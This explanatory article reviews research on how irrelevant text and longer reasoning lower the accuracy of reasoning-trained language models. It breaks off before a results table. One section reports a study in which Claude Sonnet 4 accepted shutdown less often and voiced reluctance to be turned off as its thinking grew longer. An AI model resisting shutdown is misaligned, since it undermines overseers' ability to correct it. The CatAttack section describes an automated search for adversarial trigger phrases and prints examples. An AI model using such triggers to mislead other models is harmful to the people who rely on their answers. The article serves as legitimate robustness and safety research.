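# Distraction by irrelevant text in reasoning-trained language models, and when longer thinking lowers accuracy

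## What reasoning-trained models are and how distraction is measured

A reasoning-trained model, which many papers call a "large reasoning model", is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples, and the current flagship models from OpenAI and Anthropic work the same way. A distractor is text that is added to a problem but does not change the correct answer. Ordinary prompts often contain such text, as when a search tool returns a document on a related subject or someone pastes in a whole email thread to ask about one date. Researchers have reported that a model writing out its reasoning sometimes recognizes that a passage is irrelevant and ignores it, and sometimes dwells on the passage instead.

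### From tokens to reasoning budgets

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A hundred tokens is about eighty words of English. The model writes by computing a probability for every possible next token, picking one, adding it to the text so far and repeating. The choice is partly random, so the same question asked twice can get different answers.

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so it is at a disadvantage when it has to answer a hard question immediately. Writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, eases that limit because the model can use the steps it has already written to compute the next one. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey of research on how these models work internally, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that a reasoning-trained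 model computes no more deeply per token than the model it was trained from, and that the improvement comes from the longer text.

Older language models would write a chain of thought if a user asked for one. Reasoning training makes models do this routinely and favors the kinds of reasoning that lead to correct answers. Developers commonly begin by training the model to imitate worked solutions, then use reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the text it wrote on successful attempts more likely. In the simplest version, the reward depends only on the final answer. A reasoning trace (the text of the thinking before the final answer) that includes irrelevant material but reaches the correct answer therefore gets the same reward as one that stays on topic.

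Hu and colleagues trace much of the resulting gain to the habits of checking results, backing out of dead ends, setting sub-goals, and working backwards from the goal. Reinforcement learning helps models that already have these habits but does little for those that lack them. It is less clear how much checking helps when a model is answering a question. Some work in the survey suggests that when a model rechecks its reasoning, it mostly confirms the answer it already had. If so, rechecking would seldom correct an error caused by a distractor.

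Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, rather than during training. The usual measure is the number of reasoning tokens. OpenAI tells developers to expect from a few hundred to tens of thousands per answer, so the reasoning behind a one-line reply can be at least as long as a short book chapter.

A reasoning budget is the amount of thinking a user requests. Users used to set it as a number of tokens, such as the 10,000 allowed in the sample request in Anthropic's *Extended thinking*. Newer models mostly take an effort level instead. OpenAI's levels run from "none" to "max", and different models accept different parts of that range. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes effort as soft guidance, since the model decides for each request whether to think and how much, and treats the exact token budget as a legacy setting. According to Amazon's AWS guide *Adaptive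 thinking*, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 return an error if a user fixes a token budget or tries to switch thinking off. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra also does not accept the "none" setting. Experimenters therefore cannot get a baseline with thinking switched off from these models.

More thinking usually raises accuracy, especially on mathematics, code and other problems with many steps. A longer trace has room for more steps and, according to *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026), also lets the model verify and correct its own work. The model can use the extra tokens to extend a single trace or to write several in parallel, from which a program selects an answer, such as the most common one. Nearly all research on distraction concerns extending a single trace.

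The gain has limits even on clean problems. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) describes traces that continue without improving accuracy and sometimes lower it, which researchers call overthinking. The useful length also seems to depend on the model. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that different training methods give models different "reasoning horizons", so that some stay coherent over long traces and do better on hard problems as a result, while others do best with short traces regardless of difficulty.

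### Inverse scaling

Inverse scaling means that accuracy falls as something that normally improves a model increases. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, used the term for larger models doing worse than smaller ones. Their public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, drew 99 entries and produced 11 winning tasks. In one, the model must answer questions after the prompt redefines a familiar symbol (π as 462, for instance). Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, gave nine of the winning tasks to reasoning-trained models, and accuracy mostly stayed flat or rose as the reasoning budget grew.

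Inverse scaling in test-time compute means that accuracy falls as a model thinks longer. It needs separate evidence, because longer thinking doesn't necessarily lower accuracy on tasks where larger models do worse.

Such trends can also reverse. McKenzie and colleagues distinguish U-shaped scaling, where accuracy falls and then recovers, from inverted-U scaling, where it rises and then falls. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found the recovery on six of the eleven prize tasks once the models were large enough. That result concerns model size, but accuracy might also recover with longer thinking, so a decline between 1,000 and 4,000 reasoning tokens does not show what happens at 16,000.

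### Kinds of distractor

Experimenters have used very different sorts of irrelevant text, and a model that shrugs off one may stumble on another.

- An appended sentence has nothing to do with the problem. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, follow a question about coin flips with the information that cats sleep for most of their lives.
- An embedded puzzle or piece of code sits in the middle of the problem and looks like something to solve. Gema and colleagues begin with "You have an apple and an orange", insert statements about probability or snippets of Python, and then ask how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2.
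- An unrelated document or chat comes along with the problem, as it might in a system that searches files or keeps a conversation history. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, pair a science question with, for example, a stretch of some other person's conversation with a chatbot.
- A hard negative resembles the material a model needs but does not help with the answer. An invented example: the question is where a novelist was born, and the added passage describes the birthplace of the novelist's sister.
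- An instruction-like remark reads as advice or a command. Rajeev and colleagues append "Remember, always save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments" to a question about a shop's monthly revenue. The revenue is $4,000 with the remark or without it.

The sentence about cats and the remark about saving are both query-agnostic triggers, meaning fixed text that anyone can attach to any problem. A hard negative has to be written for each question, and Lee and colleagues had a language model do that. The red herrings in *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) are similar to hard negatives. Each is a passage, typically 37 words long, that looks relevant to a graduate microeconomics problem but plays no part in the solution.

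Rajeev and colleagues also append the question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?", which is a borderline case. It counts as a distractor by the definition because it leaves the correct answer unchanged, but unlike a fact about cats, it suggests a specific wrong number. A model that adopts that number may be deferring to the user, which is a different weakness from failing to ignore irrelevant text. McKenzie and colleagues use "distractor task" to mean an easier task that a model can mistake for the real one, even though no irrelevant text has been added, such as answering a question as though the word "not" were missing from it.

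### Two questions that often run together

The claim that reasoning models are easily distracted can mean two things. It may be a comparison between models, about whether reasoning training reduces the harm a distractor does. To test this, an experimenter gives the same problems, with and without the distractor, to models that have had the training and models that have not, then compares how much accuracy each group loses. Akimitsu ran this kind of experiment, giving both versions of sixty problems to thirty-eight models and sorting the models by whether they reason by default, can reason but do not under the test's settings, or have no reasoning mode.

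The claim may instead be that longer thinking increases the harm in a single model. To test this, the experimenter holds the model fixed and varies the length of the trace.

Reasoning training and longer thinking can each raise or lower accuracy, in any combination. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models both solve 98% of a set of clean problems. With a distractor present, the model without reasoning training drops to 75%, while the reasoning-trained model drops to 97% when it thinks briefly and to 90% when it thinks at length. In this example, reasoning training helps a great deal and longer thinking hurts. The reasoning-trained model is the better choice, and it works better with the effort turned down. Its lower accuracy with longer thinking doesn't show that the training was a mistake.

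Models with and without reasoning training also tend to differ in size, age and maker, so a difference in how much accuracy they lose to distractors may have another cause. Comparing one model with thinking on and off avoids this problem, but it measures only the effect of the thinking, because the model has had the training either way. Testing whether longer thinking worsens distraction also requires measuring accuracy at each length on the same problems without distractors. If accuracy falls just as far on those, longer thinking is lowering accuracy in a way that isn't specific to distraction.

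### Three scales of harm

Suppose a model answers 98% of a set of problems correctly without a distractor and 94% with one. Its accuracy falls by 4 percentage points, and it loses about 4% of its correct answers (4 out of 98). Its error rate rises from 2% to 6%, so the error multiplier (the error rate with the distractor divided by the error rate without it) is 3. The same result can therefore be reported accurately as four fewer correct answers per hundred or as three times as many errors.

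In symbols, if *a* is accuracy without the distractor and *b* is accuracy with it, the loss in points is *a* − *b*, the share of correct answers lost is (*a* − *b*)/*a*, and the error multiplier is (1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*). The choice matters most when the models under comparison start from different levels. Here is the same invented model beside a weaker one:

| | Correct without distractor | Correct with distractor | Points lost | Share of correct answers lost | Error multiplier |
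|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | 98% | 94% | 4 | 4.1% | 3.0 |
| Weaker model | 70% | 60% | 10 | 14.3% | 1.3 |

The stronger model is less than half as fragile as the weaker one when measured in points, but more than twice as fragile when measured by the multiplier. If the stronger model is the one with reasoning training, whether the training appears to have helped depends only on which scale is used.

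Percentage points are the natural scale for estimating how many extra wrong answers to expect. The multiplier is more informative when errors are rare and each one is serious, but it is unstable near perfect accuracy. In a test of 100 problems, the multiplier of 3 comes from six errors with distraction and two without. If the model had made only one error without distraction, the multiplier would be 6, and with none it would be undefined. The share of correct answers lost is unstable when a model gets few problems right even without distraction.

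The main papers use different scales, so their headline numbers are not comparable without conversion. Rajeev and colleagues report error multipliers, Lee and colleagues report the relative fall in a model's score, and Akimitsu reports points and the share of correct answers lost.

### Two ways to vary the length of thinking

Experimenters cannot set the length of a reasoning trace directly. They can only ask the model for more or less thinking, or measure how long its traces are without such a request. Gema and colleagues did both, calling the first controlled overthinking and the second natural overthinking.

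In the controlled design, researchers request a reasoning budget in the prompt. For most models, Gema and colleagues specified a number of tokens, such as 1,024 or 4,096, and told the model to use all of them. For OpenAI's models, they used the built-in low, medium and high settings. They then grouped the answers by requested budget and plotted each group's accuracy against the average number of tokens in its traces. They asked every question at every budget, so the high-budget groups did not contain a larger share of hard questions. However, trace length follows the requested budget only loosely. The request may also change more than the length, since a model told to use 4,096 tokens has to keep writing if it finishes the problem early. Gema and colleagues therefore also tried a milder prompt that gave the model a budget but allowed it to use less.

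The natural design puts no budget in the prompt. The model answers each question five times at the same setting, and its traces vary in length because it chooses tokens partly at random. The experimenter ranks each question's five traces by length, then compares accuracy at each rank across all questions, from shortest to longest. Ranking within each question again keeps difficulty out of the comparison, and the model isn't instructed to keep writing. But because the experimenter doesn't assign the lengths, a trace may be long because the model was already confused.

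## The view that longer thinking makes models more distractible

The claim that longer thinking makes a model worse at ignoring irrelevant text comes mainly from Gema and colleagues. They did the work in a fellowship program at Anthropic and posted it in July 2025. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the final version that December. Earlier research had mostly treated overthinking as a waste of tokens. Gema and colleagues argued that it also lowers accuracy, even on questions that a model answers correctly with almost no thinking.

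All nine of the team's models had been through reasoning training, so the results show how longer thinking affects a given model and leave open whether the training itself helps with distraction. Because existing benchmarks showed little or no harm from longer thinking, the team built new tasks to find some. The results show that longer thinking does harm on some tasks, but they don't establish that such tasks are common.

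### Counting two fruits

In the question about an apple and an orange, the prompt adds that the model isn't sure what type they are, then includes a distractor. In one example, the distractor is a friend's riddle that gives a 61% probability that the fruits are "exactly a Red Delicious apple and a Navel orange". The prompt ends with "Calculate how many fruits you have."

The answer is 2, and finding it takes no calculation, despite the word "calculate" in the question. The 61% is about the varieties, and there are two fruits whether or not the friend is right about them.

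A second version of the task uses Python code in place of the probabilities. In one example, the friend runs a line of code and says it is related to the fruits. The line divides the factorial of 3 by the greatest common divisor of 8 and 12 and drops the remainder. The factorial is 6 and the divisor is 4, so a model that works through the code correctly gets 1, which has nothing to do with the fruits.

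Gema and colleagues generated 2,500 questions of each kind, 500 for each number of distractors from one to five. Since the answer is always 2, they could add distractors without making the underlying question harder. They did not include a baseline set of counting questions with no distractors, so the one-distractor questions are the nearest substitute within the task.

### How the experiment varied the thinking

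Three of the nine models came from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4), three came from OpenAI (o3-mini, o4-mini and o3), and three were open-weight models, which anyone can download (Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1). All nine date from the first half of 2025, so they are several generations behind the current models.

In the controlled design, the requested budgets for the Claude and open-weight models ran from 0 tokens through 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 up to 16,384. The prompt paired the number with a keyword such as "think", "think harder" or "ultrathink", which the researchers took from Anthropic's guide to its coding tool, and included an instruction in capital letters to use every token. For a budget of 0, the researchers switched thinking off in the Claude models and gave the open-weight models an empty, already closed thinking section. They could not switch thinking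 off in OpenAI's models, so those results begin at the low effort setting. They ran every budget three times. In the natural design, they gave the models the same questions with no budget in the prompt.

DeepSeek R1 wrote far more than the Claude or OpenAI models when given the same token budget, so a budget of 4,096 tokens did not represent the same amount of reasoning for R1 as for o3. The researchers counted a change as a real trend if accuracy moved by more than 2 percentage points and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. These intervals are probably a little too narrow because the researchers treated three answers to the same question as independent. This matters for borderline trends but not for the drops of ten points or more that the argument relies on.

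### What happened to accuracy

When the prompt included probability statements, Claude Opus 4 got nearly every question right with little or no thinking. As its reasoning traces got longer, its accuracy fell to around 85–90% in both designs.

Accuracy also fell for the other two Claude models. Sonnet 3.7's accuracy fell even with a single distractor, while Sonnet 4's and Opus 4's fell only with several. If long traces were harmful in themselves, the two Claude 4 models should have become less accurate on the one-distractor questions too. However, the comparison isn't at equal trace lengths, because the Claude models also wrote longer traces when the prompt contained more distractors.

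DeepSeek R1's accuracy showed no clear trend when it was given requested thinking budgets. When it chose its own length and the prompt contained five distractors, its accuracy was 70% for the shortest of its five traces and 30% for the longest. This is the steepest fall on the task, but it is hard to interpret because confusion might cause both longer traces and wrong answers.

OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini stayed close to perfect accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini improved with a larger budget when there were several distractors and became slightly less accurate in the natural design, but stayed above about 92%. Gema and colleagues note that o3 wrote shorter traces on this task than Opus 4 or R1, which may partly explain why its accuracy held steady. Even at high effort, o3 may never have reached the lengths at which Opus 4 became less accurate.

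The results differed when the distractor was Python code. Under requested budgets, Opus 4's accuracy fell further than it had with probability statements, from near-perfect to about 80%. All three OpenAI models improved as their effort rose, but they started low and remained less accurate than Opus 4 was at its largest budget. The paper's summary that OpenAI's models "resist distractors" fits the results for probability statements much better than those for code.

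The table below shows whether accuracy rises or falls as thinking gets longer. The paper's summary table and its appendix differ on some of the smaller effects, and entries are marked "unclear" where one shows a slight fall and the other shows only noise.

| Model | Probability statements, requested budget | Probability statements, natural length | Python code, requested budget | Python code, natural length |
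|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Falls | Falls | Falls | Noisy |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Claude Opus 4 | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| o3-mini | Flat, near perfect | Flat, near perfect | Rises | Rises then falls with three or more distractors |
| o4-mini | Rises with several distractors | Falls with several distractors | Rises | Falls with three or more distractors |
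| o3 | Flat, near perfect | Flat or a slight fall | Rises | Rises with one distractor, rises then falls with more |
| Qwen3-32B | Rises, then levels off | Falls | Unclear | Unclear |
| QwQ-32B | Rises, then levels off | Falls | Flat | Flat |
| DeepSeek R1 | Flat or noisy | Falls steeply | Flat | Unclear |

Gema and colleagues conclude that more thinking lowers the accuracy of most models on these counting tasks, particularly in the natural design. The table supports "most" in only one of its four columns, the natural design with probability statements, where seven of the nine models decline. Under requested budgets, where the researchers chose how much thinking to ask for instead of leaving it to the model, only the Claude models decline clearly. The firm result therefore applies only to one developer's models. The two Qwen models did better on the probability statements with a little thinking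 than with none.

### How a model leaves the right answer

The researchers published some of the traces, and one of them shows Opus 4 giving up a correct answer. The question mentions a board game and a video game. It then gives a 13% probability that they came from abroad and a 61% probability about who gave them as presents. A friend adds that a total above 38 is highly unlikely and that the total is very likely divisible by 2. With thinking switched off, Opus 4 answered 2, after a few lines in which it noted that 2 is even and well below 38. (It wrote those lines as part of its answer, so the comparison is really between a little reasoning and a lot.)

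Given a budget of 16,384 tokens, Opus 4 started with "at least 2 games" and soon wrote that it was probably overcomplicating the problem. It then wrote that the precise percentages might be a hint, looked for an even number below 38 related to 13 or 61, and chose 26, which is 13 times 2. It returned to two games, describing that reading as straightforward, but then abandoned it because the percentages and the word "Calculate" seemed to suggest something more complex, and gave 26 as its final answer.

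In both designs, Gema and colleagues found that the model takes up the irrelevant details, considers the simple answer, and then goes back to the details. Zhou, Ling and colleagues, in *When More Thinking Hurts*, also associate extended reasoning with models abandoning correct answers.

Even slight wavering can noticeably change a model's accuracy. Suppose that each time a model reconsiders, it drops a correct answer with probability *p* and recovers from a wrong one with probability *q*. After many rounds, its accuracy settles at *q*/(*p* + *q*), regardless of where it started. With invented values of 2% for *p* and 10% for *q*, a model that starts at 100% falls to about 92% after five rounds and eventually to about 83%, while one that starts at 60% rises to the same 83%. The same habit of reconsidering can therefore lower accuracy on questions the model gets right immediately and raise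 it on questions it often gets wrong. This may partly explain why accuracy fell for Opus 4 and rose for o3 on the same Python questions, though nobody has measured *p* or *q* for either model.

In many traces, the model tried to find a use for every piece of information in the prompt. The researchers acknowledge that this habit may be desirable in general. Most of the numbers in a textbook problem are there for a reason, and a model that skipped details would miss real conditions. In the question about games, two of the friend's remarks concern the total, and a careful reader would have to check them to find that they add nothing.

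The instructions can't fully explain the decline, because the Claude models' accuracy also fell on the probability questions in the natural design, where the prompt set no token budget, and in a third condition that allowed them to stop early. The instructions may still have contributed, since a demand in capital letters to spend 16,000 tokens on a list of two items could reasonably suggest a trick.

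### Questions that look like famous puzzles

The traces suggested another source of error. The models seemed to judge a prompt full of probabilities to be difficult because it resembled a hard problem. To test this, Gema and colleagues wrote 812 trivial questions that imitate well-known paradoxes.

In the birthday paradox, for example, there is a 50.7% chance that at least two people in a group of 23 share a birthday, which most people find surprisingly high. The imitation includes a room of *n* people and the 50.7% chance, but the question is how many rooms there are, so the answer is 1. Google DeepMind put a question of this kind on a recruitment page in February 2025 to screen out applicants who were using language models.

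In the controlled design, all the models tended to answer these questions more accurately as the number of distractors grew, and o3 gained the most. Of the 812 questions, 92 had no added distractors and the rest had one, three, five or seven. The researchers attribute the gains to the added text disguising the puzzle. A model that recognizes the birthday paradox starts to solve it instead of answering the question asked, and this is less likely when the familiar wording is buried among other material.

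The reasoning that the researchers could read fits the first half of that explanation. Responses typically opened with a remark that the problem resembled the Birthday Paradox or the Sleeping Beauty paradox, and then applied that paradox's elaborate solution. OpenAI did not release the reasoning of o3, the model with the largest effect, so the explanation for o3 rests on accuracy figures alone.

Being misled by familiar wording is also separate from inverse scaling. Opus 4 and R1 did become less accurate on the imitation puzzles as they thought longer. But when no thinking length was set, o3's accuracy was roughly stable across lengths, so its trouble with familiar wording did not clearly grow with more thinking. On these puzzles, adding irrelevant text can sometimes help, if it breaks a misleading association set up by the rest of the prompt.

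### Predicting grades

The remaining tasks are less like ordinary cases of irrelevant text. In one, the model reads a record of a real student's daily habits and predicts the student's grade on a scale from 0 to 10. The record lists hours of study, sleep, exercise, social life and extracurricular activities, along with stress level and gender. Some of these factors have little relation to grades in the dataset, so the task tests whether the model relies on the ones that do.

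One student studied for 6.2 hours a day, slept for 6.4, spent 9 on physical activity and got a grade of 7.3. Without thinking, Opus 4 predicted 7.2. With a budget of 1,024 tokens, it factored in exhaustion and predicted 6.7. With 16,384 tokens, it inferred that so much exercise and so little sleep must have done serious damage, and predicted 5. Each step of the reasoning sounds sensible, but the predictions became less accurate as the budget grew.

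The same drift appears across the 500 students in the test. The table shows correlations for Opus 4 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship.

| | Real grades | Predicted, no thinking | Predicted, smallest budget | Predicted, largest budget | Predicted, largest budget with 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with study hours | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.84 |
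| Correlation with sleep hours | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Correlation with the real grade | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.62 |

When Opus 4 used thinking, it gave less weight to study hours, the best predictor of real grades, and more to sleep, which is almost useless as a predictor. Gema and colleagues describe this as a shift toward plausible but wrong factors, which also include stress level. They interpret the shift as getting progressively worse with longer thinking, but for Opus 4 most of it occurs between no thinking and the smallest thinking budget. From there to the largest budget, the correlation between its predictions and sleep barely changes.

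When the prompt included the records and grades of 8 or 16 other students (last column), Opus 4 relied on study hours at every budget, and the decline with longer thinking disappeared for nearly all the models. In the traces, models looked for the most similar student among the examples and adjusted from that student's grade. The exception was o3-mini, which still got worse with longer thinking.

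Examples help only if they resemble the test case. The researchers made a variant of the grade-prediction task in which more study correlates with higher grades overall (0.63) but with lower grades within each group of students (about −0.96). Predictions were off by 0.2 to 0.25 grade points when the examples came from the test student's group, and by 1.2 to 1.5 when they came from another group. Varying the length of thinking from 100 to 20,000 tokens changed neither error.

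The grade task may add little to the case about distraction, because it partly tests whether a model's assumptions match one set of records. A model with no examples cannot know that sleep hardly matters among these students, and sleep may well affect grades elsewhere. The evidence of a decline is also less consistent than for the counting questions. By the paper's main account, only Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and o3-mini declined consistently under requested budgets, while Qwen3-32B improved. In the natural design, most trends were flat or noisy.

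### Logic puzzles

In a "zebra puzzle", several people stand in a row, and each has a different hobby, drink, sport and so on. The model has to work out who is where from clues such as "The squash player is immediately to the left of the person who likes fishing". Gema and colleagues took 200 of these puzzles, with grids from 5×5 to 8×8, from an existing benchmark. All the puzzles include distracting clues except the 8×8 ones, which the extra clues would have made too long.

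Unlike the counting questions, these puzzles need a lot of thinking. The researchers estimate that filling in an 8×8 grid takes 64 deductions at about 100 tokens each, or 6,400 tokens if the model makes no mistakes. This is well within the largest budget of 16,384 tokens.

Under requested budgets, according to the appendix, accuracy rose with more thinking for all three Claude models and o3-mini, and was noisy or flat for the rest. Elsewhere, the paper describes accuracy as rising, falling, then recovering at the longest lengths for the two Claude 4 models, and as simply falling for DeepSeek R1. In the natural design, however, all nine models did worse on their longer traces, according to the appendix text. One figure caption contradicts this for the Claude models, but it repeats the wording of the requested-budget caption, so it is probably a copying error.

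The 8×8 puzzles offer a rough check on whether distraction is the cause. Under requested budgets, o3 improved with more thinking on them and showed no reliable trend on the smaller puzzles, as one would expect if distracting clues kept longer thinking from helping. But the 8×8 puzzles are also the largest, and extra thinking can help more on larger puzzles regardless of distraction. The sample is also small, with about 50 puzzles of each size if the 200 divide evenly.

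In the natural design, the decline appeared across the different grid sizes, including the one without distracting clues. The two published traces come from an 8×8 puzzle. In the shorter trace (6,205 tokens), the model worked through the clues in order and found the right position, 8. In the longer one (21,774 tokens), it kept finding apparent contradictions, doubted sound deductions, tried one arrangement after another, and answered 5. No irrelevant clue had misled it. Gema and colleagues call the common thread in these tasks a loss of focus, but the longer puzzle traces went wrong through excessive self-doubt, which can occur without a distractor.

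### Questions about being shut down

Gema and colleagues also ran a safety test without distractors, in which they gave the models multiple-choice questions about whether they would mind being turned off. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the answers that accept shutdown 60% of the time when it thought least and 47% when it thought most. Over the same range, o3's rate rose slightly, from 72% to 76%, and R1's stayed at 71–72%.

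Without thinking, Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any sense of self-preservation. At the largest thinking budget, it often wrote about reluctance and losing the chance to help people, while questioning whether such a preference was real or simulated. The test records a model's questionnaire answers, not what it would do if someone tried to shut it down.

The shutdown questions were one of fifteen sets on safety-related behavior, such as seeking power and accepting changes to one's goals. The researchers concentrated on this set because its trends were clear, while most of the others were flat or noisy for most models. Across the 135 combinations of nine models and fifteen sets, a few would probably have shown a trend by chance. A fall of 13 points over 953 questions is too large to dismiss as chance, but it comes from one model on one questionnaire.

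The result matters to the wider argument because thinking changed the answer even though the prompt contained nothing irrelevant. The researchers conclude that developers should run safety tests at many reasoning lengths, because a model that gives reassuring answers after thinking briefly can give different ones after thinking at length.

### Where longer thinking did no harm

The most useful negative result comes from a version of the same counting question in which Gema and colleagues replaced the probabilities and code with remarks about AI alignment, cognitive biases or philosophy. One remark was that 90% of models agree with the user's view that there are 4 items, and another was about whether the essence of an apple might differ from one observer to the next. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect at every reasoning length, and the largest drop was about 2 percentage points.

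This makes it unlikely that long thinking about a trivial question is enough to produce errors. The distractor's content matters too. The researchers suggest that models can ignore material unrelated to counting. But Python code is hardly closer to counting fruit than a statement that there are 4 items, and the code caused far more errors. Probabilities and code may instead distract the model because they give it something to work out, which a remark about philosophy doesn't. If so, the harmful distractors are those that look like unfinished problems. The experiment wasn't designed to separate these explanations.

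The team also found no inverse scaling when it ran Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on four standard sets of grade-school arithmetic word problems. One of the sets is directly relevant because its problems contain irrelevant sentences. The team selected the hardest distractors in this set, GSM-IC, which stay on the problem's topic, involve the same sort of people and use numbers of a believable size.

They attribute the difference to difficulty, because the irrelevant sentences in GSM-IC are simple statements, while their own distractors are harder than the question they surround. The harm might also have appeared with longer traces, since the models wrote fewer than 1,000 reasoning tokens on the arithmetic problems, which is less than they wrote on the counting questions with probability statements. The three models tested included only one Claude model and did not include Opus 4 or R1. The flat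 result is good evidence that an irrelevant sentence in a school math problem did not make longer thinking harmful for those models at the lengths they used, but it doesn't show what would happen at 10,000 tokens.

Gema and colleagues acknowledge that most of their tasks are synthetic, and they worry that such tasks may understate the problem because real prompts involve more complicated interactions. The tasks could just as well overstate it, since they designed the counting prompts to mislead, and real prompts rarely surround a list of two items with five probability riddles. The results are also compatible with OpenAI's finding that more thinking can make a model more robust to adversarial attacks, because even in these experiments the direction of the effect changed with the model and the distractor.

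## The view that one irrelevant sentence is enough to mislead reasoning models

The counting questions surrounded a trivial problem with up to five riddles or lines of code. Other researchers have reported that a single added clause or sentence can make a reasoning-trained model fail a math problem it would otherwise solve. The evidence comes mainly from two papers. Apple researchers published the first in October 2024, soon after OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. Rajeev and colleagues published the second in March 2025, on CatAttack, their method for finding distracting sentences. Neither team varied how long the models thought, so the results concern only whether and how often one sentence can mislead these models.

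### One unneeded clause

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, built their test from GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems. They turned 100 of the problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. For a variant called GSM-NoOp, they added a statement that sounds relevant but has no bearing on the answer. ("No-op" is a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing.)

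In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The smaller kiwis still count, so the total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted five and answered 185. In another, Liam buys school supplies at stated prices. The problem mentions that prices were 10% lower last year and asks how much he should pay now. The correct answer is $291, but OpenAI's o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90.

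The table gives the results for the two o1 models and for three models without reasoning training.

| Model | Correct without the clause | Correct with it | Points lost | Share of correct answers lost | Error multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% | 15.3 | 17% | 3.1 |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% | 28.5 | 30% | 6.2 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% | 31.8 | 34% | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7% | 54.1% | 37.6 | 41% | 5.5 |
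| Llama 3 8B | 74.6% | 18.6% | 56.0 | 75% | 3.2 |

Even o1-preview lost about one in six of its correct answers when a single irrelevant clause was added to each problem. It lost about half as many points as GPT-4o, while o1-mini did only slightly better than GPT-4o. Reasoning training may account for some of these differences, but the models differ in other ways too.

The extra length of the problems doesn't explain the loss, because o1-preview remained accurate when the added text was relevant. In two other variants, Mirzadeh and colleagues added one or two clauses that change the answer, such as a lower rate for the later minutes of a phone call. The model scored 95.4% with one added clause and 94.0% with two.

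Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning. School problems seldom contain a number that the solver doesn't need, so a model may learn to turn every statement into an operation. Some models, for instance, multiplied whenever a problem mentioned a discount. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a LessWrong forum post that re-ran the test, disputes their conclusion on the ground that many of the added clauses are ambiguous.

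*Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) reproduces a conversation in which OpenAI's o3, a later model than o1, also tries to use the numbers in an irrelevant added sentence. One conversation doesn't show how often this happens.

### How CatAttack found its phrases

A GSM-NoOp clause has to fit its problem. Rajeev and colleagues at Collinear AI, ServiceNow and Stanford wanted query-agnostic triggers, which work on any problem unchanged. They automated the search by having one language model propose additions to a math problem, DeepSeek V3 try to solve the result, and another model judge the answer. V3 has no reasoning training and is much cheaper to run than R1, the reasoning model they were targeting. They then gave R1 the altered problems that V3 had failed.

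| Stage of the search | Problems remaining |
|---|---|
| Sampled | 2,000 |
| V3 solved the original | 1,618 |
| V3 failed an altered version | 574 |
| R1 also failed it | 114 |
| The alteration had left the meaning unchanged | about 68 |
| R1's answer differed from a human's correct solution | about 55 |

The last two rows apply the percentages, 60% and then 80%, that Rajeev and colleagues found by checking the problems by hand. In the other 40% of R1's apparent failures, the alteration had changed the problem, so the original answer may no longer have been correct.

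The 574 failures are weaker evidence than they look, because the search tried up to 20 altered versions of each problem on V3 and counted a single wrong answer as a failure. A model that made random errors on just over 2% of attempts would fail at least once in 20 tries on about 35% of problems, the rate the team observed. The search collected candidates, and a separate test is needed to show that they work.

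The team picked three problem-independent phrases from the verified failures and illustrated each with a pair of V3's answers.

- "Remember, always save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments." After this advice, V3 put a shop's monthly revenue at $4,625 instead of $4,000. One gets $4,625 by assuming that the owner must save a fifth of her profit before paying back the cost of opening, so V3 probably treated the advice as a condition of the problem.
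- "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives." The question was about the chance of getting at least 10 heads in 12 coin flips when the first two are heads. V3's answer changed from 7/128, which is correct, to 7/32. The wrong answer is what comes of dividing by 2⁸ instead of 2¹⁰, an ordinary slip with no visible link to cats.
- "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" The question was about Bob's weight, and the paper prints the change as 171.43 to 160. But 160 is the correct answer, so the two numbers are probably the wrong way round. If so, the suggestion of 175 pulled V3 to a wrong answer nearby.

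Rajeev and colleagues write that people ignore such sentences when solving a problem. This is probably true, but the team offers no direct data on people, as SafetyNews points out in *Outfox AI with a cat* (2025).

### The test on 225 problems

For the main test, the team drew 225 problems at random from the nine sources in NuminaMath, a large public collection that ranges from school exercises to olympiad questions. They added each phrase to the end of the problems and ran R1 and a smaller model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, six times on each version. The smaller model is "distilled", meaning its developers trained it on R1's outputs.

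R1's error rate was 1.5% on the original problems and 4.5% with the triggers, by a combined score that counts a problem as failed if any of the three phrases led to a wrong answer. The distilled model's combined rate was 8%, which the team gives as 2.83 times its normal rate, so the normal rate was about 2.8%. Here are the error multipliers for each phrase, assuming that the results table numbers the phrases in the same order as the table that introduces them:

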